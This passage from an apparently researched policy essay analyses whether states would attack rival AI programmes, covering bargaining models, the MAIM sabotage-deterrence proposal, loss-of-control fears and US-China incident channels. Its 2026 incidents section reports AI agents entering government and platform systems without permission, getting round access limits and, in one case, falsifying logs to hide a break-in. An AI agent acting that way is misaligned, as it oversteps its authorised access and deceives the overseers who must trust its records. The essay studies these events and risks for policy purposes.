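Now suppose a search has only a 20% chance of detecting a hidden programme, and the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the state has started building. After a search that finds nothing, the rival should still put the chance of a hidden programme at 44%. If the rival would lose 6 from a war and 15 from the state finishing a weapon, attacking is better whenever that chance is above 40%. The rival therefore attacks, even though there is a 56% chance that no programme exists.

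As with inspection deals, greater wealth would help to deter a secret programme if cheating put that wealth at risk, but it would help much less if the weapon also became more valuable.

A summary of the theory on the political science blog Duck of Minerva applies it to the 2003 Iraq war. In September 2002 Saddam Hussein agreed to let United Nations inspectors return after nearly four years, but their inspections gave ambiguous results. Western governments could not responsibly conclude from the intelligence they had that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. The United States attacked, and it later became clear that Iraq had no such weapons.

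Iraq's history probably made it harder for inspectors to reassure anyone. After the 1991 war the United States learned that it had missed some nuclear sites, so finding nothing this time proved less than it would have elsewhere. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid on Osirak had helped create the hidden programme behind those suspicions. The theory doesn't fully explain the war, though. The United States had openly favoured removing Saddam since 1998, and a government that wants a war for other reasons may be less careful about the evidence.

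Bas and Coe's 2012 model covers a different kind of uncertainty, in which everyone knows that a programme exists but not how far it has got. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) extends the idea to a state that chooses how much to invest while its rival observes it imperfectly. Without an agreement, the rival waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it attacks too early, and sometimes the state gets the weapon first, as the Soviet Union did in 1949.

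### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear programmes are vulnerable because they depend on a few buildings. The largest AI data centres are just as easy to see from space, and an attacker could also hit their power supply. But a developer can spread its computing more widely than Iraq could spread a reactor. If twenty equal centres share the work and an attack destroys five, three-quarters of the computing is left. Any centres the attacker doesn't know about will survive too, as some Iraqi sites did in 1991.

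A state that lost its data centres might wait years for new chips, especially if it had to import them. But unlike a reactor, a trained model can be copied, and the copies could run on surviving chips. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1,000 surviving chips would still be enough to run 10,000 AI researchers. An attack would therefore do the most damage before the rival had trained the model that the attacker feared, which is also when the attacker would have the least evidence of a threat.

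An AI programme has no clear point at which it becomes dangerous. A nuclear programme needs a certain amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, and a test shows everyone that it has succeeded. Even with such markers, American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years. Without them, a government that planned to wait until the last moment to attack an AI programme would not know when that moment had come.

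Uncertainty about AI's military power may protect AI programmes for now. Bas and Coe argue that states seldom fight over a technology that nobody has yet, because most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly. War becomes more likely once everyone knows what is coming and expects it to change that balance a great deal. A convincing demonstration of AI's military power could therefore make attacks more likely, even if the state staging it wanted only to deter its enemies. States whose planners already assume the worst might attack before any demonstration.

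Civilian uses have not protected nuclear sites. Osirak was attacked even though France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and international inspectors had access to it. West Germany was helping to build Bushehr to generate electricity, and Iraq bombed it as part of a campaign against Iran's economy, so its civilian value may have made it a more attractive target. A data centre that ran hospitals and factories would matter far more than either plant. A rival would lose by destroying those services only if it relied on them too, so the effect of abundance again depends on who shares in it.

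The leading AI states can retaliate, which is probably the most important difference from past cases. Except in wars already under way, strong states have mostly struck much weaker ones. Similarly, in the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, which Bas and Coe use to illustrate their model, the Maori tribes that first got guns from European traders attacked tribes that had none. They knew that more ships would soon arm the others too. By some estimates, the wars reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

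Nuclear-armed states have had their nuclear programmes attacked at least twice. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, long after Israel is thought to have built its first bomb, and Iran targeted the same site in 2025. Both attacks took place in wartime and achieved little. Fuhrmann's survey contains no peacetime strike on the programme of a state that could answer with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered such a strike in 1969 but did not go ahead.

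The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified give some reason to worry about the United States and China. The two fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is highly autocratic. But the United States chose not to attack in 1964, when China had no nuclear weapons, and an attack would be far more dangerous now. A Chinese attack on American AI would have even less precedent, because all the states without nuclear weapons that were struck in the survey were non-democratic.

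The hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s and American missile defence in the 1980s may be closer parallels than Osirak, because in both cases one nuclear power was trying to build something that could give it an advantage over another. Both programmes alarmed the Soviet Union, and neither led to an attack. But the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon within a year of the first American test, and it could hope to overwhelm a missile shield with more warheads. A state that expected a rival's lead in AI to be permanent would have less reason to wait.

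## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage will discourage such bids. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either superpower would have ruined both.

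### How MAIM is supposed to work

The argument is that a state that is behind would sabotage the leader's superintelligence project before the leader could finish. The state that is behind feels unsafe either way, because a leader in control of superintelligence could subdue everyone else, and a leader that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. The leader would foresee the sabotage and hold back.

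Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible measures, each more escalatory than the last. The first is spying, followed by covert sabotage, which makes a project go badly without revealing why, and then open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres come next, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

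Defending against such attacks would be slow and expensive. Building data centres deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states, and that it needs no treaty, only shared recognition of the situation.

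Whether the threat of sabotage deters the leader depends partly on what the leader gets by holding back. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 100 to it, a slower advance shared with its rival is worth 60, and a sabotaged race leaves it with 20. It should race unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 50% chance of succeeding. If AI makes the shared advance worth 90, a chance above 12.5% is enough to deter it. So even an unreliable threat can work if the leader can share in the abundance without winning. This holds only if the leader trusts its rival not to race in secret, since otherwise holding back is worth much less than 90.

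Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep MAIM stable. They propose understandings not to fortify data centres, similar to the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defences, which protected nuclear deterrence. They also want states to make clear what each step on the escalation ladder means, to build large data centres far from cities, and to let inspectors (perhaps AI ones) distinguish threatening projects from everyday services. Inspection would be the hardest of these measures to carry out, for the reasons given earlier.

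### Would the rival expect to lose everything?

IAPS restates MAIM as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Second, this leads China to attack American AI projects, delaying them by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The same logic would apply if the roles were reversed. It would also apply to Russia, which might have more reason to attack because it has less hope of competing in AI.

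Oscar Delaney, who wrote the review, puts the chance that the first claim is true at about 70%. The claim could be false because even superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, or because China might not see the danger in time. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Spies could tell them what an American laboratory was building, but not how it would change the balance of power. If progress is too fast, China may notice too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to react.

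Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps, and to reach some fields long before others. Discoveries will still need testing, and new products will still need factories, so neither side should face a single moment when it must act or lose. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking suggest that China also sees a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

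In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND researcher Karl Mueller suggests that China might even be content for the United States to reach advanced AI first. China could follow quickly, learn from American work through espionage, and expect to apply the technology better. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. A state with this plan has little reason to sabotage the research it hopes to copy. IAPS counters that China has fewer AI chips and might not keep up even if it had the same models.

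Mueller thinks that what leaders believe about advanced AI matters more than how close it really is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives some evidence for this from a series of exercises at RAND, in which participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They disagreed largely because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, however.

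### Would it attack, and would the attack work?

IAPS gives the second claim about a 60% chance, assuming the first is true. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) contains the best-known objections. As Mazarr recounts them, there is no obvious point at which a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and intelligence about it is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If one side reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it could use its new power to block the attack.

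They also warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even if each side rarely made mistakes, a false alarm could become likely over time. Suppose each side assesses the other's programme every month and, when nothing dangerous is happening, has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that something is. Over five years, the chance that at least one side raises a false alarm is about 91%.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have responded to critics, and IAPS draws on their response to set out the counterarguments. One is that a threat can work without a clear trigger. Russia doesn't know which flight into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful. Another is that a state can show where its limits are by escalating slowly, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. If this is right, most false alarms would lead to a damaged project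 and a dispute rather than a war.

These replies are fairly convincing where the leader knows it is racing. They help less if the leader thinks it is doing ordinary commercial research and doesn't realise it has alarmed anyone, because the first act of sabotage would then look like unprovoked aggression. A leader that wants to race can also expand its computing in small steps, none of which seems worth a crisis.

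The objection about hundreds of targets applies mainly to missile strikes, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on quieter methods. But Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide or deny may also achieve less. The leading state can repair the damage, and its trained models may survive elsewhere. If it is nine months ahead and sabotage sets it back six, it keeps a three-month lead. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up from automated research. At that pace, the leading state would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in those three months, before its rival could start automating its own research.

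In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that Iran was willing to hit such targets once fighting had begun, but it was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and the sites were not on American soil.

An attack on American soil would risk severe retaliation. IAPS adds that because AI is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, a limited attack may look larger than the attacker intended. Abundance would strengthen that tie, since far more of daily life would depend on the same data centres. This should make rivals more reluctant to attack and any attack harder to contain.

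### Would the leader back down?

IAPS also gives the third claim a 60% chance. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a settlement in which both countries survive as great powers would meet most American aims. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But American hawks might see compromise as weakness. China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might think China was bluffing. The United States might also keep developing AI in hardened or scattered data centres.

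Delaney estimates the chance that all three claims hold at about 25% (70% × 60% × 60%). The same figures imply a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That is about two-thirds of the chance that MAIM works. The percentages are one researcher's judgement, but anyone who finds the first two claims convincing and the third doubtful should regard MAIM as a route to war.

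Mazarr objects to the nuclear analogy. He argues that nuclear peace depended on second-strike forces, whereas MAIM depends on each side's readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the attacker has much less to fear from going first when the target is a computing project rather than a population. That is true, but the lower risk also makes an attack more tempting.

### Who is most likely to attack?

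In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war, and apply it to three scenarios in which pressure to act might lead to fighting. They find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start one than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. This differs from the assumption in MAIM that the state behind in the race is the more likely attacker.

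A state's expected gain from attacking a rival's AI project is the chance that the project would matter, times the chance that the attack would stop it, times the value of stopping it.

| Attacker's aim | Chance the project matters | Chance the attack works | Value of stopping it | Expected gain | Expected cost of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevent a rival's monopoly** | 30% | 40% | 100 | 12 | 25 |
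| **Preserve its own monopoly** | 80% | 70% | 40 | 22 | 10 |

The state in the top row has more at stake, because its survival may depend on the outcome. But it doesn't know whether AGI will be decisive, and it has to attack without AGI. The monopolist has less at stake, but it attacks because it has seen what AGI can do and can use it both to attack and to limit retaliation.

A monopolist is also much like the declining state in Powell's model, since its lead will disappear if others catch up. If its AI is expected to bring great wealth, most of that wealth still lies ahead, which was the condition that made preventive war most attractive when defeat was not too damaging. The state nearest to abundance is therefore not necessarily the most relaxed.

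*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the same study, makes the comparison in terms of preventive attacks instead of preventive war. The difference matters because sabotage could be common even if war is unlikely. The newsletter Import AI sees a dilemma in this research, because leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but those who believe it could become very powerful may be more willing to attack.

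### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller sorts ways to prevent an attack into three approaches. A state can protect its AI programme so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate so that an attack would do its rival more harm than good, or reassure its rival so that an attack would seem unnecessary.

A state can protect its AI programme by hiding and hardening facilities, spreading them out and keeping spares. It pays for most of this in advance, and a rival can then look for any remaining weak point. A cheap attack can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. For example, sabotage that costs 1 and has a 2% chance of preventing a loss of 100 has an expected benefit of 2. Mueller's version of this approach can include striking the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war that the state wanted to avoid.

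Nuclear and conventional forces probably deter large attacks on American or Chinese data centres. They are much less useful against small attacks, especially if the victim can't prove who was responsible. A threat to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not work at all, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to stop the leader's.

A potential attacker also considers how bad peace would be, and reassurance aims to make peace look better. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. The state leading in AI could offer joint development, shared technology or more openness about its plans. Mueller thinks such rewards tend to work best when they are continuous and stop if the other side misbehaves. Unlike a single large payment, a steady share of the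 wealth from AI would fit this description well.

The approaches can conflict. Sharing technology calms a rival but also makes it more capable, and a state that protects its AI well gives up the vulnerability that would reassure a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to stay vulnerable, because a fortified one suggests that its owner is preparing a bid for dominance. Mueller disagrees, and regards most measures that protect AI as fairly harmless because they add little offensive military power. Both could be right at different times. A backup power supply protects a hospital's AI services today, but a rival would see it as protecting a decisive weapon if the same data centre were about to produce one.

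In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI sector resilient and prepare to counter the military capabilities that an adversary might get from AI. They advise against both organising policy around winning the race and slowing progress down. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to stop it. This strategy resembles the advice to protect second-strike forces and has the advantage of not depending on a rival's promises. However, its success depends on countermeasures arriving as quickly as the capabilities they have to counter.

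Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual restraint, in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for disruption. Mazarr accepts that the two states trust each other too little for the promises to be enough by themselves. The investment could also undermine the promises, because one state's effort to keep up may look to the other like an effort to win. But a state that kept its promise without investing might become unable to defend itself against its rival.

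### Can a state promise not to use its lead?

Mazarr's promises concern attacks on AI programmes, but the rival's deeper fear is what the leader will do with its AI afterwards. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They reply that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust, and they examine how the United States could show that it would not use advanced AI to destroy another country's independence.

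One of the two main obstacles identified is the power shift problem, a form of the commitment problem in which penalties that restrain the United States today may not restrain it once it is far stronger. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

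The type shift problem is that the state's intentions may also change once it can dominate others, even if its leaders stay the same. Suppose a rival would lose 30 from a preventive war and 100 from subjugation, so it attacks if the chance of subjugation exceeds 30%. It sees only a 10% chance that the American government is aggressive today. If it also thinks that a quarter of restrained governments would turn aggressive on gaining such power, the chance of subjugation rises to 32.5%, and it attacks a government it believes is probably peaceful.

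These problems weaken the kind of signal that Kydd studied, which works because a greedy state that holds back gives up a conquest. A greedy state that expects a decisive advantage in AI gives up nothing by waiting. It will accept almost any loss now to avoid a preventive war, and may even accept a larger one than a peaceful state would, because it expects to dominate later. Spending money to show good faith is therefore very weak evidence on its own.

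Patell and Guest think measures that give a state more to lose by breaking a promise have a better chance of working. For example, the United States could strengthen Congress's control over the first use of force, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. Each would help a little, but new rules for AI-designed weapons might also make rivals think such weapons were coming.

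A more ambitious possibility is to make domination physically difficult. Patell and Guest take up Drexler's 1987 idea of "active shields", weapons that can't be used to start a war. Such a weapon might work only after an enemy attack, or switch itself off outside a permitted area. The second kind is easier to build, because a weapon can detect its location more reliably than it can detect who started a war. Rivals would still have to verify the restrictions, and the shields would have to make up a large part of the United States' arsenal, because otherwise it could attack with its other weapons.

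The United States doesn't have to make its restraint completely convincing, because a rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will get one. If the rival thinks each of these is 80% likely, the United States only has to persuade it that the chance of America using the advantage against it is below about 59%. The risk of subjugation then stays under the 38% at which the state in the earlier example attacked. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

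### Why growth can weaken a promise

A state can give itself a stronger reason to keep a promise by depositing something valuable with a third party, to be forfeited if the state breaks the promise. As with the bond mentioned earlier, economic growth can make the deposit too small to matter.

In this example, today's American output is 1, and the United States would gain the equivalent of 20% of its output at the time if it dominated its rivals. The table compares a fixed deposit of 0.5 with one that is always worth 30% of output.

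| Output | Gain from domination | Fixed deposit | Growing deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5, promise holds | 0.3, promise holds |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5, promise fails | 3, promise holds |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.5, promise fails | 300, promise holds |

The fixed deposit stops deterring attack once output passes 2.5, far below the level that writers on abundance have in mind. Diminishing returns to wealth don't change this, because a state that takes 2 and forfeits 0.5 still ends up richer.

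Growth would not weaken the promise if domination brought only a fixed amount of loot, worth 0.2 at any level of output, because the deposit of 0.5 would keep its value relative to the prize. But growth again weakens the promise if the prize is prestige or the spread of an ideology, because a state that already has plenty would hardly notice losing 0.5.

Patell and Guest suggest several ways round the problem. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, though the threat of losing artefacts seems unlikely to deter a government that could dominate the world. They take the idea of using computer chips as the deposit more seriously. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. It would keep most of the benefit in peacetime, but the host could seize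 or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

A state strong enough to subdue its rivals might also be strong enough to take back the chips it had placed with a host state as a deposit. It would have to do both at almost the same moment, before the host could destroy the chips, which is harder than doing either alone. But the chips are a good deposit only while they are scarce. If AI and automated factories could replace them cheaply within weeks, losing them would do the United States little harm.

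## Could fear that a rival will lose control of its AI lead to an attack?

A government's promise not to use advanced AI against other countries gives them little protection if the government can't control the AI. Loss of control means people can no longer meaningfully limit what a system does, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. A state might attack a rival to prevent this, even if it was sure the rival wanted only security.

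### How this differs from fear of a rival's strength

Signs of good intentions, like Gorbachev's troop cuts, do little to reduce this fear, because a well-meaning government can still have careless engineers. Evidence of competence, such as outside tests of the rival's models or proof that it can shut a system down, would help more. The state that is behind in the race may be more worrying than the leader, since it may skip safety work to catch up.

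Offers to share wealth don't directly make an accident less likely, though they might make a state more willing to accept the risk. Suppose again that welfare is the logarithm of wealth, and that a state expects 200 units, for a score of 5.30. Doubling its share would raise the score to 5.99. If a loss of control scores −100, the larger share would make up for only about a 0.7% added risk of losing control. Sharing might do more good indirectly, by giving both states less reason to hurry.

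### The argument for attacking

The argument for an attack, which MAIM's proponents also use, is that a loss of control would harm everyone, that the rival is racing and cutting corners, and that it may be too late to act if the attacker waits.

The harm from losing control of an AI would depend on how powerful it is. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take no position in *The Manhattan Trap* on how likely a loss of control is, and note that experts disagree. Developers might specify the wrong goals, or a system might learn goals other than those specified, and power would be useful for a wide range of goals. But a runaway system would threaten every country's survival only if it could overwhelm armed forces. A weaker one might do most of its damage in the country that developed it.

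The claim that a rival is cutting corners is plausible, because a race gives states a reason to move resources from control research to making AI more capable. But the attacker is usually racing too, so the claim also applies to its own project.

Whether waiting is dangerous depends on how suddenly AI improves. Katzke and Futerman argue that control methods may stop working when a system becomes many times more capable, and that a sudden jump would leave no time to develop new ones. Mazarr expects a long series of serious but separate dangers, including some losses of control, and doesn't think attacking a rival's AI would remedy them. If he is right, governments will probably get warnings before the worst can happen.

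There is little evidence that fear of a rival losing control of its AI would be enough to make a state attack. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the explanation it quotes is that they would feel threatened by the leader's AI, not by an accident with it. Fear of an accident could still lead a state to attack if it was already close to doing so. In an earlier example, a state put its risk of subjugation at 34%, just below the 38% at which it would attack. An independent 10% chance of an equally bad loss of control would raise its combined risk to about 41%, which is above that threshold.

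### Would an attack reduce the risk?

Even if the whole argument is correct, an attack makes sense only if it reduces the chance of a loss of control. Suppose two states each have an AI project, and each project has an independent 10% chance of ending in a loss of control.

| | Risk from attacker's project | Risk from rival's project | Chance of at least one loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 10% | 10% | 19% |
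| **Attack ends the rival's project** | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| **Attack ends the rival's project, but the attacker then rushes its own** | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| **Rival rebuilds in secret and both rush** | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| **No attack, and both take more care** | 5% | 5% | 10% |

A perfectly successful attack nearly halves the risk, but an agreement to take more care does the same without a war. The attack makes things worse if it leads either state to hurry. A rival that had lost a data centre would probably rebuild somewhere hidden, where outsiders couldn't check its safety work. Sabotaging a training run might also damage a model's safeguards but leave most of its abilities intact.

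Bombing the data centre may be too late if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere. By then the AI's owner would presumably want to stop it as much as anyone else, and other states might achieve more by offering help.

An attack could still reduce the risk if both sides used the delay it caused for safety research, but they would have to cooperate on this soon after one had attacked the other.

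### Why a race may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make such a race self-defeating. A state races because it expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage. But an AI that powerful would threaten the state's own survival if the state lost control of it, and the sudden jump in ability that such an advantage requires is the hardest kind of progress to control.

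They add that a state could win the race and keep control of its AI but still lose its democracy, because the few people in charge of the AI would also have overwhelming power at home. Suppose a race brings a 20% chance of war, then a 10% chance of losing control and a 30% chance of losing democracy. The winner would avoid all three only about half the time.

One of their examples shows why a state might race anyway. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as a loss of control, racing is the better choice. The example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also brought a 12% chance of a ruinous war, the combined risk would be just over 20%, and holding back would be slightly better. An agreement that cut the chance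 of a Chinese project below 10% would also make holding back better, even without the risk of war.

*The Manhattan Trap* therefore treats the race as a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt. Each state's payoff in the paper is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above about 11%. The threshold was 92% in the earlier example of security seekers deciding whether to arm.

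The threshold is this low because racing alone has a payoff of only 2. A government that trusted its engineers might value it at 12, and would then race even if it was certain that its rival would not. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes President Trump as saying in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". His remark suggests a value much closer to 12 than to 2.

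### Enforcing a treaty by force

Some proposals would limit AI by treaty and use force against states that ignored the limits. In a 2023 *Time* article quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if, for example, a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips. He thought governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war between nations.

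A treaty would have some advantages over a state acting alone. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and an attack backed by many governments after a public warning would look less like a bid for dominance. But a country outside the treaty would never have accepted the rule, and it might suspect the enforcers of using safety as a pretext to cripple a competitor.

Force would also be hardest to use against the countries whose AI posed the greatest danger, because a strike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war. A strike on a country with a few data centres and no nuclear weapons would be more like Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

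Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement. They argue that rational states would not want to build superintelligence if they trusted others to hold back, and that the prospect of conflict might be enough to deter the rest. This is convincing for governments that share their view of the danger, but a treaty would mainly have to restrain governments that don't.

There is little sign of such a treaty. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

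### What AI agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, entered or probed several outside computer systems without permission. The table covers the main cases involving OpenAI. It draws on VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* and a Russian-language report by The Insider.

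| Target | What the agents did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, June | One agent entered without permission and got round access limits | OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records |
| Hugging Face, an AI platform, July | Nearly 700 agents broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs | OpenAI's chief executive called it the most serious case the company had found |
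| US Education Department | One agent apparently tried to hack the civil rights office's website and failed | The department found no effect on its website or databases |
| US Census Bureau | One agent used login details it had found online | It obtained only public data |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Agents posted SEC data on an online forum | The data were public, and the SEC knew of no access to private information |

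These cases are far less serious than AI overpowering an army, but they show that agents can break into computer systems without anyone ordering an attack, and that the developer may not notice quickly. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June intrusion on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

It was also hard to tell who was responsible. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce found further activity on the websites of the US Justice Department and several states, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

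### Could a government mistake an accident for an attack?

The American and Australian governments did not treat these incidents as attacks by a foreign state. US agencies checked their systems and reported little or no harm. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who works on AI policy, said the agents had no bad intentions and were relentlessly trying to finish their tasks, according to the French-language site Perspectives Med. Officials also had some warning. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that former officials had raised the possibility of such unintended intrusions in August.

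This calm response is weak evidence about how rivals would behave. OpenAI is American, Australia is a US ally, and OpenAI itself disclosed much of what happened. The Chinese government might react very differently if American AI agents entered one of its databases and falsified the logs, because spies also hide their tracks and the intrusion could look like espionage.

Suppose a government discovers that AI agents from a rival country have entered a database of health statistics, and that an accident is three times as likely as a deliberate attack to involve such an odd target. If the government initially saw a 30% chance of an attack, this evidence reduces it to 12.5%. In a crisis, it might start at 80%, and the same evidence would reduce that only to 57%.

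A warning from the rival could help. Suppose a government would promptly report 80% of its accidents and pass off 10% of its attacks as accidents. In the crisis, a prompt report would cut the chance that the incident was an attack from 57% to 14%. However, once states expect such reports, silence would raise that chance to 86%, even though a government could easily be silent because its own company had not yet noticed the accident or told anyone about it.

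### The US-China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Before that week's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

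After the summit, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The Arabic news site Arab48 pointed out that the White House did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would require its use.

Experts interviewed by VOA had different views of which incidents would lead to a call. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's higher threshold, most of the 2026 cases would probably not have led to a call. Triolo added that both governments would first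 have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents to them.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods could give each country some evidence that the other can control its AI, which promises of peace can't provide.

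Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous in the interview and said that the United States must stay ahead.

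### A fear that rivals share

Fear of accidents may be the easiest fear for rivals to address together, because neither side gains if the other loses control of its AI. They can reduce that risk without settling who should be stronger.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war while they remained enemies. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. None of the attackers described earlier struck a nuclear programme to prevent an accident.

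The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 is a closer parallel in one respect, because a failure in one country harmed its neighbours. The Soviet Union admitted the accident two days later, only after Sweden had detected radiation. No state responded with force, and five months after the accident governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. But by the time other countries learned of the explosion, an attack could not have prevented it, whereas a state that expected an AI disaster next month might still be able to prevent it by attacking.

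The United States and China already have similar arrangements for their armed forces. In November 2026 their militaries held talks on crisis communication in Washington and on the safety of ships and aircraft in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel could borrow from these arrangements, though OpenAI tracked what its agents were doing less reliably than navies track where their ships are.

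Sharing safety methods may be harder with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. A lock that prevents unauthorised use doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon. Accident reports and shutdown procedures would probably give away less, so rivals may find those easier to share first.

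## Could chips, energy and talent cause conflict before abundance arrives?

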